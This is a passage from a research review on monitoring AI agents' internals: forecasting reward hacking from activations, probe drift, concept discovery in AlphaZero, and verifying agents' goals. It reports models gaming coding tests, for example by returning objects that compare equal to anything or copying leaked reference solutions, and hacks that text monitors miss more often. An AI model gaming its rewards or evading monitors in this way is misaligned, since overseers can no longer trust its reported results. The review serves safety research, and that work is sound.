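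Deng and colleagues had more success with a mitigation based on the same idea. They first trained the model briefly on clean examples and recorded the main directions of change. During reinforcement learning, they kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions. Under ordinary training, the true reward peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.190 after one pass through the data and reached zero after two. With the restriction, the true reward was between 0.510 and 0.529 after two passes, depending on how many directions they kept.

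The model still learned the task when its updates were restricted, and the true reward peaked slightly higher than under ordinary training, so slower learning alone probably doesn't explain the delay in hacking. The comparison with the two rival methods is somewhat uneven, because the restriction relies on a set of clean examples and the rival methods are not described as using one. Hacking may also have been only postponed. With one direction, the proxy reward stayed below the hacking level for 400 steps, but with five or ten, the paper claims this only for the first 200.

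### Signals that rise before hacking is common

Beigi, Jin and Huang (*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, 2026) come closest to tracking one internal quantity throughout a training run in which the model learns to hack its reward. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model with an incomplete set of tests as the reward, and used a complete set to measure real success. The model could cheat in three ways, such as returning an object that counts as equal to anything. By the end, it passed 86% of the tests in the incomplete set. Its pass rate on the complete set peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%.

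Beigi and colleagues gave every checkpoint the same tasks and candidate solutions, and asked whether each solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might exploit a gap between the two. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The researchers also recorded the activations just before each answer. At step 200, they subtracted the average activations for low-graded examples from those for high-graded ones to get a direction for each ability. They then measured how active these directions were at the other checkpoints.

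| Ability | Appears in activations | Appears in answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a solution is correct | step 22 | step 27 |
| Predicting what the tests accept | step 43 | step 47 |
| Working out how to exploit the tests | step 96 | step 103 |

All three abilities appeared well before sustained hacking, which began at about step 164 and is defined as at least 25% of answers being hacks in two evaluations in a row. But in an example that the paper prints, the model already uses an exploit at step 40. The directions also come from step 200, after the model had learned to hack, so nobody could have used these readings as a warning at the time. The activations gave only four to seven steps' more notice than asking the model directly.

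The paper forecasts hacking from the model's answers rather than its activations, using the share of known hacks for which the model showed all three abilities. Among checkpoints where under 5% of current answers were hacks, the hacking rate 20 steps later was 5% if this share was low, 18% if intermediate and 37% if high. These figures come from 200 checkpoints, but neighbouring checkpoints from the same run are similar, so they amount to far fewer than 200 independent tests.

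A further experiment shows why false alarms are hard to define. Around step 180, Beigi and colleagues switched a copy of the model to the complete tests. Hacking fell from 40% of answers to 3%, but the score stayed at about 0.73. When they restored the incomplete tests, hacking returned to the 25% level within 22 steps. An alarm based on the score would therefore have been wrong about the model's behaviour under the complete tests, but it would have correctly warned that hacking could easily return.

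Deleting the three directions from the activations cut the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, more than deleting random directions did, and lowered coding accuracy only from 61% to 59%. The model therefore seems to use the three directions when it hacks. Deleting them also reduced partly correct solutions and increased ordinary failures, so the directions are not specific to hacking.

Barez and colleagues report a model that predicts future reward hacking with an AUC of 0.82, using ordinary training statistics. The result comes from *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026), which studies models trained on learned estimates of human preferences and is subtitled a "mechanistic taxonomy". Barez and colleagues list the inputs as the reward model's uncertainty, how far the policy has drifted and how varied its outputs are. The first describes the grader, and the other two describe changes in what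 the agent writes. None of them requires reading the agent's activations, so the result doesn't show that internals can forecast reward hacking.

These statistics are still useful as a baseline that an internal monitor should have to beat. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) provide another baseline by predicting, before a run starts, when hacking will take over. Their simulator learns from a few smaller runs, and it predicted the median onset in new training set-ups with a relative error of 11.3%. The initial hacking rate alone did not determine the onset, which also varied between repeated runs.

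### What developers report about their own runs

Technical reports on training runs describe checks on code and text. *Maco-RL* (2026), which covers training agents for several kinds of task, reports that models found reference solutions left in software archives and version histories. In one early run, this happened in 12.33% of all attempts at one set of coding tasks and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. The developers removed the leaks they found and protected the test files. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes running each submission in a separate environment and having a second model inspect the ones that passed. Submissions that the second model classified as hacks received no reward.

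These counts and classifications are the developers' own, and outsiders would need the training records to check them. They also depend on which cases the developers or their judges recognised as hacks. Reading selected transcripts can show that a behaviour occurred, and often how, but establishing a trend requires measuring the same quantity on the same inputs at every checkpoint, as Beigi and colleagues did.

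Text monitors are a strong alternative to internal ones. *RH-Detect* (2026) combined material from eleven public datasets and found AUCs of 0.817 to 0.962 for off-the-shelf language models on its main task. These scores are not directly comparable with Wu and Tang's 0.97, which comes from one experiment on one kind of hack. The four best text monitors were less accurate on two datasets, and the paper identifies long tasks that involve tools as the area that most needs work.

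Earlier training can also make hacks harder for text monitors to detect. Khursheed and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to follow a written constitution that forbids gaming evaluations, then rewarded it for hacking in coding tasks. The model still learned to hack, and monitors caught a smaller share of its hacks than they did for a model trained without the constitution. An internal signal would be most valuable in cases like this, but the researchers tested only behaviour and text.

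Internal readings can protect a training run only if developers act on them. In the procedure Barez and colleagues set out, developers decide in advance what quantity to monitor, what range is acceptable, and how to respond to a breach, such as by changing the data or going back to an earlier checkpoint. If a breach occurs, they intervene and then test whether the problem returns. Barez and colleagues found individual steps in published work, but no published system that carries out the whole procedure at scale.

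### Inspecting the data before training

Developers can also use internal readings before training to find examples that would teach a model unwanted traits. Barez and colleagues describe persona vectors, which are directions in activation space for traits such as sycophancy or malice, extracted automatically from a written description of the trait. Changes in a model's character during fine-tuning correlate strongly with movement along these vectors. Developers can therefore project training data onto a vector before fine-tuning to flag datasets and individual examples that would induce the trait.

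Researchers can apply a similar approach to preference data, in which each example pairs a better answer with a worse one. They can look for the concepts that distinguish the two, such as a particular style or agreement with the user, and let people decide which ones the reward should encourage.

This kind of inspection has limits. Barez and colleagues cite work in which a model picked up another model's hidden bias from training data containing only number sequences, whose meaning would not have revealed the bias.

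Khalifa and colleagues' experiments would make a good test of data inspection. They collected solutions from a stronger model and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. Hacks can pass too, and about 1.2% of these solutions, fewer than 200, were hacks. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did not learn to hack from reinforcement learning alone. When it was trained on these solutions before reinforcement learning, it did learn to hack, and its hacking rate reached 96% by the end.

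Researchers could run an internal detector on the same data, count the hacks it finds and the honest solutions it wrongly flags, and then repeat the training without the flagged examples. The detector might have to find nearly all the hacks, because in smaller models trained on sets of 2,000 examples, cutting the share of hacks from 20% to 5% delayed hacking but didn't prevent it.

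## Why readings become harder as the agent improves

As an agent improves, it gets into different situations, which changes how often the things a probe detects occur and so how many of its detections are false. For example, a monitor for reward hacking raises mostly false alarms when hacks are rare, even if it judges most answers correctly. The agent's network also keeps changing, and it may come to use concepts that people don't have. A falling probe score alone doesn't show which of these changes caused it.

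### A better player meets different situations

Suppose researchers have a probe that detects whether a Sokoban agent has trapped a box. Its sensitivity is 90%, meaning that it raises an alarm in 90% of situations with a trapped box. Its specificity is also 90%, meaning that it stays silent in 90% of situations without one. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, also depends on the share p of situations with a trapped box:

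precision = 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

A clumsy early agent might have a trapped box in half of its situations. Out of 1,000 situations, the probe raises 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so its precision is 90%. A later agent might have a trapped box in only 5% of its situations. Out of 1,000, the probe then raises 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so its precision falls to about 32%, even though the probe and the way the network represents trapped boxes are the same.

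Accuracy would not reveal the problem. It is 90% in both cases, and a probe that never raised an alarm would be 95% accurate on the later agent. The alarm rate is misleading too, because it falls only to 14%, nearly three times the true rate. Researchers who know the sensitivity and specificity can correct for this:

true rate = (alarm rate − 0.1) / 0.8

With an alarm rate of 14%, this gives 5%. The correction recovers the average but can't identify which alarms are false. The probe would need a specificity of about 99.5% to restore a precision of 90%. In practice the problem is probably worse, because the boxes a strong agent still traps are likely to be the subtle cases.

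The usual remedy is to score every checkpoint on the same situations, as McGrath and colleagues did with positions from human chess games. The concept is then equally common in every test, but the tests don't cover anything absent from those situations.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that people lack, and one of their measurements suggests how much of the network's activity a set of human positions can miss. In the journal version of their paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, they compare the rank of the network's activations on grandmaster games and on AlphaZero's own games. Rank is the number of independent directions the activations cover. In layer 19, it was 7,857 for human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's, about 5% higher. The raw positions had almost equal ranks, 730 and 728, so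 the extra directions don't simply reflect more varied positions. However, rank counts a direction even if the activations hardly vary along it, so the extra directions may matter a great deal or very little.

Researchers could keep the fixed set of situations, add a second set from the newest agent's games, and score early and late checkpoints on both. If the late checkpoint does better on both sets, the network has probably changed. If it does better only on the new situations, the result is harder to interpret. The late network may have learned something that matters only there, or the early network may do badly because it was never trained on such situations.

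### When the network's internal directions move

Even on a fixed set of situations, a probe's score can change because the network now stores the concept differently. Researchers can use a frozen probe, which keeps the weights it learned at one checkpoint, or retrain the probe at each checkpoint.

Suppose an early network stores a concept along one direction, and the frozen probe measures how far the activations extend in that direction. If training later rotates the concept's direction by an angle θ without changing its strength c, and nothing else affects the reading, the frozen probe measures

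c′ = c cos θ

After a rotation of 60°, the reading is half of what it was. An alarm set to go off at 60% of the original reading would never sound, although the network holds exactly the same information. A retrained probe would find the new direction and score as well as before. Comparing the two scores on the same test situations therefore helps to narrow down what has happened:

| Frozen probe | Retrained probe | Likely explanation |
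|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | The network still stores the concept in much the same way |
| Falls | Steady | The information is still there, but its direction or scale has changed |
| Falls | Falls | The information is harder to extract from this layer with a linear probe |
| Steady | Falls | Retraining went wrong, since it could have kept the frozen probe's weights |

When both scores fall, the network may have lost the information, moved it to another layer, or stored it in a form a linear probe can't detect. Testing other layers and slightly more complex probes would help distinguish these possibilities.

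Retraining a probe requires correct labels at every checkpoint. A program can supply them for trapped boxes, but labelling deception in a long task takes careful human judgement. A developer monitoring a training run may therefore have to rely on a frozen probe, the kind that drift affects.

It isn't clear how much drift to expect. Barez and colleagues describe it as a general problem, but Wu and Tang found that their shortcut direction hardly moved during reinforcement learning, at least on everyday sentences. Beigi and colleagues effectively used frozen probes in reverse, applying directions from step 200 to earlier checkpoints. If the model first stored an ability along a different direction, their method would have detected it late, so internal readings may have been able to give more than the four to seven steps' warning they found. No published study seems to compare frozen and retrained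 probes throughout an agent's training.

### Shrinking representations and inactive neurons

If retrained probes for many unrelated concepts get worse together, the network's whole representation may have deteriorated. Deep reinforcement learning is prone to this. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) traces the first report of "dormant neurons" in such agents to 2023. During training, the activations of these neurons gradually fall close to zero in nearly every situation. Dormant neurons are one sign of plasticity loss, in which a network becomes less able to learn from new data.

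Another sign is a fall in effective rank, which measures roughly how many directions the activations make substantial use of. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) gives the formula

erank(Φ) = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

where Φ is a table of activations with one row per sample, and pₖ is the kth singular value's share of the total. (The singular values measure how strongly the activations extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions.) With four equally strong directions, the effective rank is 4. If one has 97% of the total and the other three have 1% each, it is about 1.2. When UniZero, an agent that plans with a learned world model, collapsed in performance on Atari games, its effective rank declined as well.

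The deterioration can start before the agent's score falls. *AltNet* (2025) reports that in soft actor-critic, a widely used training algorithm, the number of inactive neurons rose steadily and a related measure of rank fell, even though performance looked stable at first. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) found that in 400-million-step runs with ordinary training, the share of inactive neurons rose faster after about 200–300 million steps, around when returns began to fall. Two methods that reset selected neurons kept the share nearly flat.

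Larger networks seem more vulnerable. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found more inactive neurons, lower rank and worse returns in deeper networks. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that inactive neurons accumulated in the value networks of large agents, but that removing many of the connections largely prevented this. The training objective also matters. In *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026), rank stayed high when training encouraged activations to spread evenly in all directions, but fell steadily in the unmodified agent.

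Effective rank and the share of inactive neurons can give conflicting readings. In *PRIME* (2026), which trained agents to control drones in an emergency communication network, the agent with the most inactive neurons (around 40–45%) also had the highest effective rank, at 8–10. The proposed method had 10–20% inactive neurons but a rank of 7–8. The paper suggests that noise from the nearly silent neurons inflated the first agent's rank. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that, in a newer type of network, a standard count of inactive neurons based on activations misses some that have lost their capacity to learn, so the paper measures gradients instead.

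We can learn little from this evidence about whether better agents are harder to read, because the clearest deterioration occurred in agents that were stagnating or getting worse. But it is another possible explanation for falling probe scores that researchers need to rule out in long training runs. A layer whose activations cover only r directions can't support more than r independent linear readings, so a probe's score may fall for reasons unrelated to its concept. Reporting rank and neuron activity alongside probe scores would help researchers check for this. In the chess study, probes for material got worse in the later layers as AlphaZero grew stronger, but many other concepts remained decodable, which suggests a change in how the network handled material rather than a general collapse.

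### Concepts that people do not have

Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's training history to find concepts that human players don't use. They compared two versions of the program rated 75 points apart and kept the positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions chose different moves. These positions are likely to involve something the program learned late in training, when it was already very strong.

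For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a worse line that it had also considered. They then looked for a direction v in the network's activations that satisfies

v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ at every step t

where zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations t moves into the better and worse lines. Among the directions that satisfy these conditions, they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which favours simple directions. (A direction of all zeros would satisfy the conditions as written, so the working version presumably requires a minimum gap.) The direction represents something that the better plan has more of throughout. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

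Many such directions are useless or already familiar, so the researchers tested whether each concept could be taught. They collected other positions where the same direction separates the better line from the worse one. They then trained an earlier AlphaZero checkpoint, the student, to match the finished network's move probabilities on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. They chose a student that, before training, picked the same move as the finished network in fewer than 20% of the test positions. After 50 passes through a small set of positions, students reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play.

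Students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. But the students that trained on concept positions improved more even on random positions. So part of their gain on a concept's test positions came from general improvement rather than from learning that concept.

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers attribute the removals to the choice of student, which suggests that earlier checkpoints may have already learned many of the rejected concepts, rather than that the concepts were too strange to teach. A further test compared how well directions from human games and from AlphaZero's games reconstructed each concept. It removed 27.1% of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

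Four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
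| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The paper gives the fourth player's improvement as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 out of 16, so the 15 may be a misprint. Together the players went from 13 correct answers to 24. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts once, 13 whole-number changes with this pattern can't have a standard error below about 0.3. The gain would still be larger than chance alone would usually produce, but the second set of puzzles may have been easier, or seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the players to look for less natural moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and call the study a proof of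 concept. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would help test the second possibility.

One puzzle illustrates what the players had to learn. The grandmaster chose a natural developing move with a bishop. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose. Strong players know each of these ideas but would find the combination unfamiliar. The researchers doubted that their description fully captured the concept.

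So a concept can be missing from every human list and still be partly learnable from examples. The study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond what people can learn, because its filters were designed to select concepts that another network could learn. It also needed some of the best chess players in the world, and few fields have experts whose progress is as easy to measure.

### More mechanisms to find and check

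Even if every concept were familiar, a larger network would take more work to understand. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) gives three reasons for this in language models with more than 70 billion parameters. First, components in different layers can combine in more ways. Second, an output may depend on so many components that researchers can't attribute it to a few. The third reason, which the paper presents as a hypothesis, is that larger models may make more use of superposition, storing more features than there are neurons by letting the features' directions overlap.

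The work of checking pairs could grow quickly. The Sokoban network has 96 channels, which form 4,560 pairs. The dictionary that Du and colleagues used for a small language model has 12,288 features, which form about 75 million. Most pairs probably don't interact, but researchers don't know in advance which ones do. Even if they test features one at a time, a test with a 5% false-positive rate will pick out about 600 of the 12,288 by chance when none of them matters.

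Long tasks also make readings harder because a feature that matters when an agent chooses a strategy may be irrelevant when it checks the result. Testing a feature at 50 decision points in each of 13 checkpoints takes 650 tests instead of one. Interactions over time are even harder to describe. For example, the Sokoban agent's switching between boxes is still unexplained.

Automated methods can run many of these tests, but *Not All Attention Is Equal* treats whether they are reliable and complete in the largest models as an open question. No one seems to have directly measured how the work of checking an explanation grows with an agent's size or the length of its task. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow. The concern is reasonable, but this trend has not been measured.

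### The conjectured rise and fall of interpretability

Stronger networks might nevertheless be easier to read over some range. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah suggested that as models grow stronger, they become harder to interpret, then easier, then harder again. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) first put this view in writing in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*.

The curve starts with very simple models such as linear regression, whose coefficients are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on poor substitutes. As capacity grows, the concepts become clearer. The trend reverses around human-level performance, when models start to use concepts that are still precise but increasingly alien to people. Hubinger thought this final decline in interpretability depended on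 the overseer being an unaided human, and that with what he called an amplified overseer, interpretability might level off or keep rising.

Olah agreed at the time that the post described his views fairly accurately. A reader asked him where AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, would fall on the curve. In what he called "wild speculation", Olah said he expected the program to have abstractions that Go players lacked, and hoped that people could understand them with effort. He imagined that in the curve's final decline, useful abstractions would take more and more effort to learn. The results with the grandmasters fit that description, since the grandmasters learned some concepts from a few examples but found some solutions difficult even after seeing them.

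In a later comment on *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Olah asked people not to take the graph too seriously, since he had drawn it for a talk in about 2017 to convey a vague intuition. His evidence came from image classifiers. A model for handwritten digits is easy to understand with no hidden layer but very hard with one. AlexNet, a much larger network for classifying photographs, is noticeably easier to interpret, and the later InceptionV1 is easier still. Olah called these observations unsystematic and offered other explanations for them. The larger networks learned from harder datasets, so they may have memorised less, or they may have used less superposition. The pattern might also be specific to vision.

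In an exchange quoted in the same post, Neel Nanda objected that language models don't follow the curve, because one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones. Researchers have also worked out in detail the algorithm that small networks learned for modular addition. These networks seem to be another counterexample, but they had enough capacity to represent their task exactly, so Olah's explanation for the confusing stage wouldn't apply to them. The conjecture may make more sense if "strength" means capacity relative to the difficulty of the task, though neither Olah nor Hubinger defined it that way.

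Studies of reinforcement learning offer some support for the rising part. Many human chess concepts became decodable as AlphaZero improved, even though, as McGrath and colleagues stress, its training objective did not encourage human-like activations. In CoinRun, agents trained on more varied levels had more readable features and played better. However, both studies varied training, not network size.

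The best evidence for the final decline in interpretability is that AlphaZero came to treat material less like Stockfish does and developed concepts unfamiliar to grandmasters. But many human concepts could still be decoded from the fully trained network, so any decline was partial.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) found that four measures of interpretability improved as compute increased a thousandfold, which is evidence that scale doesn't always make a model harder to understand. But the language models in that study contain a module built to represent concepts, so the finding may not apply to ordinary networks.

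Daniel Filan, in a comment reviewing Hubinger's post, raised the more basic objection that people may not be able to recover a network's concepts even if those concepts are clear. Humans think in concepts that other humans easily understand, yet neuroscientists can't read off all the details from the brain's wiring and chemistry. Filan also noted that Go players had learned a lot from strong programs' moves and win estimates, but he knew of no new Go knowledge that came from examining the programs' internals. Schut's study has since provided a modest example of such knowledge in chess.

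The shape of the curve also depends on what the vertical axis measures. If researchers can explain 90% of a network that does 10 things and 30% of one that does 1,000, the share they understand has fallen, but the number of things they can explain has risen from 9 to 300. A commenter on the later post suggested that Olah's curve might reappear if the axis showed the total capability that people can interpret.

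No study appears to measure the whole curve. Such a study would need agents ranging from beginners to well beyond the best humans at the same task, with network size and length of training varied separately. Researchers would spend a fixed amount of time on each agent, and their explanations would be scored on how well they predict its actions in new situations and after interventions. Repeating the experiment with AI-assisted researchers would test Hubinger's suggestion that the curve's final fall depends on who is reading the agent.

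## What internal readings could show about an agent's values

Even a complete record of an agent's behaviour in training may not reveal its goal. Suppose a mouse trains only in mazes with the cheese in the top-right corner. "Reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" predict the same moves in all of these mazes, so another million of them would provide no evidence about which goal the mouse has. In terms of probability,

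odds after the data = odds before the data × P(data | cheese) / P(data | corner)

The two probabilities on the right are equal throughout training, so the odds never change. A maze with the cheese elsewhere can change the odds. If a cheese-seeking mouse would go to the cheese 90% of the time in that maze, and a corner-seeking mouse 10% of the time, one visit to the cheese multiplies the odds that the mouse is cheese-seeking by nine.

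### Rewards that behaviour cannot distinguish

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much an observer with unlimited data could learn about an agent's reward function. In the simplest case the agent acts optimally and the observer knows its whole policy. Let R₁ be the reward that the agent maximises. The observer can't rule out another reward R₂ if some function Ψ satisfies

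E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state s and action a, with the two sides equal exactly when a is one of the best actions under R₁. Here s′ is the next state, E averages over the possible next states, and Ψ acts as the value function for R₂. This condition is easy to meet. Choose almost any Ψ, give each of the best actions the reward that makes the two sides equal, and give every other action less. The agent's behaviour is optimal under the resulting reward too.

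Many of these alternatives are harmless. A reward that gives the mouse a small bonus for each step towards the cheese and a penalty for each step away can produce the same routes as a reward for arriving. Confusing a reward for reaching the cheese with one for reaching the corner is more dangerous, because the two lead to different behaviour as soon as the cheese moves. Training data don't constrain the reward at all in situations that training can't reach.

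A small change in the environment can cause the same problem. Suppose the reward depends on where an action leads, and some actions have different effects in use than they had in training. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function consistent with the training data can assign those actions any expected reward, even if the observer knows the exact value of every action in the training environment.

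These theorems describe which goals are consistent with the data, but a real training method may still favour some of those goals over others. They also assume that the agent is maximising some reward, which a network that relies on habits may not be doing. Combining different kinds of data can reduce the ambiguity, and Skalse and colleagues suggest using several environments. Internal readings might also help if they can distinguish between goals that produce the same behaviour in training.

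### What a tester gains by looking inside

A tester doesn't need to recover an agent's whole reward function to decide whether its goal is acceptable. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, looked for the equivalent of a driving test, a short set of questions that any agent could take. They use "values" to mean a reward function. An agent with policy π is ε-aligned with a human if, in every state s,

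V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε

where V* is the best achievable expected return under the human's reward and V^π is the return the agent's policy gets. The difference is the agent's regret from that state, measured by the human's reward. Alignment is exact when ε is zero.

A tester who can only sample the agent's actions can never confirm exact alignment from a finite number of samples. If the agent takes a bad action 1% of the time in some state, there is a 37% chance that 100 samples from that state won't include it. With access to the policy's probabilities, the tester could check directly that every bad action has a probability of zero. This would be feasible in a small environment such as the mouse's open grid. But many networks give every action at least a tiny probability, so the tester would have to accept bad actions with probabilities up to some small ε.

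For larger problems, Brown and colleagues make two assumptions. The agent takes only actions that are best under some reward function of its own, and that reward is a weighted sum of features the human also uses:

R′(s) = w′·φ(s)

where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w′ contains the agent's weights. Checking that the human's preferred policy is optimal under R′ isn't enough. If all the agent's weights were zero, every policy would be optimal, including the disastrous ones. Brown and colleagues therefore require every policy that is best under the agent's reward to be best under the human's reward as well.

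They turn this requirement into a list of inequalities. In one of their examples, an agent crosses an island to reach a green square. The human's reward gives white squares a weight of −1 and blue squares, which are water, a weight of −50. Suppose one route crosses three white squares and another crosses one white and one blue. Ignoring discounting, an agent prefers the dry route if

2w_white − w_blue > 0

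The human's weights give 48. An agent that weights both colours at −1 gets −1 and fails, because it prefers going through the water to taking the longer route. For the island in the example, two such questions are enough to verify any agent that meets the assumptions.

The number of questions depends on what the tester can ask about. In the table, k is the number of features and d is the largest number of states that one action can lead to.

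| What the tester can query | Questions needed for exact alignment |
|---|---|
| Sampled actions | No finite number is enough |
| Preferences between two courses of action | A number that grows only logarithmically |
| The agent's reward in a chosen state | At most k |
| The agent's value function | At most k(d + 1) |
| The agent's reward weights | 1 |

In randomly generated gridworlds, tests that used the weights or preferences made no mistakes, while tests that used actions sometimes did. Brown and colleagues also ran tests in a driving simulator, using questions based on human preferences. With a simulated human, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one needed only six questions. A pilot study with real people produced a test that was 72% accurate.

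These results suggest that access to an agent's internals could be very valuable, but a trained network has no labelled list of reward weights. Many agents do have a value function, and under Brown and colleagues' assumptions a tester can calculate the reward from it:

R′(s) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)]

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s. The calculation is informative only if the agent acts on those values. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent kept moving right after passing the point where its value estimate was highest. A tester who calculated a reward from those estimates would have checked a goal that the policy wasn't following.

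The reading would also have to be precise. Brown and colleagues prove that an agent is ε-aligned in every environment with the same reward if its reward differs from the human's by no more than ε(1 − γ)/2 in any state. With γ at 0.975 and ε at 0.1, the largest permitted difference is 0.00125. Larger differences may also be safe, but this guarantee doesn't cover them.

The assumptions are strong enough for another of their theorems to show that two environments are enough to verify alignment in infinitely many others with the same states and reward. The tester must be able to build any environment and see the agent's entire optimal policy in it, and the agent must pursue its own reward perfectly in every environment. But a network trained in one kind of maze may fail in an unfamiliar environment, and its failure would reveal little about its goal.

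### What a claim about an agent's goal has to establish

Without those assumptions, researchers have to make their case with experiments. After finding something that looks like a goal, they have to show that it affects what the agent does, that it accounts for the behaviour people care about, and that this remains true in new situations and after more training.

| Claim | Test that would support it | Result that would count against it |
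|---|---|---|
| The network represents the goal | Decode the goal in situations where rival goals lead to different places | The signal follows an object whether or not the agent is pursuing it |
| The representation causes behaviour | Change it and see whether the agent heads for the new target | Random changes of the same size have a similar effect |
| It covers the relevant behaviour | Repeat the change across the full range of decisions that matter | The agent still reaches the old target by some other means |
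| It holds in new situations | Record predictions in advance, then test them in unfamiliar environments | A simpler rule predicts the behaviour as well |
| It survives further training | Train the agent further, then repeat all the earlier tests | The same reading now accompanies different behaviour |

The maze experiments gave the strongest support for the second claim, since editing a few channels could redirect the mouse. Their evidence for the third was mixed, because real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than any edit did. The Sokoban experiments showed that agents followed the plans researchers had rewritten, but did not show what goal those plans served.

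Coverage is hard to establish because the most important behaviour may be rare. If an agent passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Over a million uses, that would be 1,000 failures. Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 method that estimates the risk of rare harmful behaviour from a small sample of queries, by tracking how the highest probability of a harmful answer grows with the number of queries. It can extrapolate to up to 1,000 times more queries. These forecasts are reliable only if the later queries resemble the sample, so an unfamiliar situation could still produce an unforeseen failure.

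Further training might also hide a goal without removing it. Barez and colleagues point out that training a model to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge may likewise only suppress the behaviour, and that fine-tuning can bring it back. A good test would therefore include training designed to bring the old goal back, as well as any training the developers already plan.

Doubts about each claim add up. If researchers are 90% confident in the first of the five claims, and 90% confident in each later claim given the ones before it, they should be only about 59% confident that all five are true.

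To test for values in the ordinary sense, researchers would have to include conflicts, such as cases where a lie would score better than the truth, and measure how much reward the agent gives up to stay honest. The island test measures a simple trade-off of this kind, between a longer walk and getting wet. Nobody has a comparable list of features and weights for a language model, and a direction that separates true statements from false ones may be unrelated to whether the model tells the truth.

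### One goal to read, or many influences

An agent's goal would be easiest to verify if the agent kept it separate from the process that pursues it. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, bases a proposal called "Just Retarget the Search" on this possibility in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Researchers would find the AI's internal concept for whatever they want it to aim at, such as the user's intentions. They would then find its general search process, which works out how to reach a given target, and set the target to that concept.

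The proposal assumes that the network has a search process that can accept a new target, and that its internal concepts match the human ones well enough. Wentworth expects researchers would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, starting while it was only partly formed. He doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, because people would still have to choose the right target, and a slightly wrong choice could be disastrous. He values it mainly as a baseline, since it removes the separate problem of a trained system pursuing something other than its intended target.

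One commenter doubted that capable systems would work this way, arguing that training should favour shortcuts because general search is slow, and that many shortcuts are useful for only one goal. Another commenter gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish. If someone changed its goal from winning to having as many pawns as possible, its methods for judging who is winning and its tables of solved endgames would be useless.

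Wentworth replied that a system can generate shortcuts for new goals automatically. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, a useful rough guide for any target. He also pointed out that people can take on very different tasks at work, which suggests they have a search process that accepts new targets. The first commenter asked what chooses those targets, since that part would also need changing. Wentworth answered that a search often calls itself to solve smaller problems, and researchers would need to reset only the outermost search. The commenter accepted that such a design was plausible but still expected trained systems to be more specialised.

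In shard theory, by contrast, there may be no single target to reset. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed the theory to explain human values, according to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI. When a person sees a friend smile, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Over time this produces a "friendship shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. Udell and Noosphere89 apply the same idea to artificial networks in a short definition for the Alignment Forum. In their account, rewarded computations become more likely to activate again in similar situations, and sophisticated shards may negotiate with each other.

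A simple way to write this picture is

score(a, s) = Σᵢ gᵢ(s) uᵢ(a, s)

where uᵢ is how strongly influence i favours action a in state s, and gᵢ is how active that influence is. Suppose the pull of the corner always has a strength of 1, while the pull of the cheese has a strength of 2 when the cheese is near and 0.5 when it is far away. The mouse then goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. A researcher who found only the cheese influence would have a correct but incomplete account, and predicting the mouse's choice in a new maze would require knowing how the strengths change.

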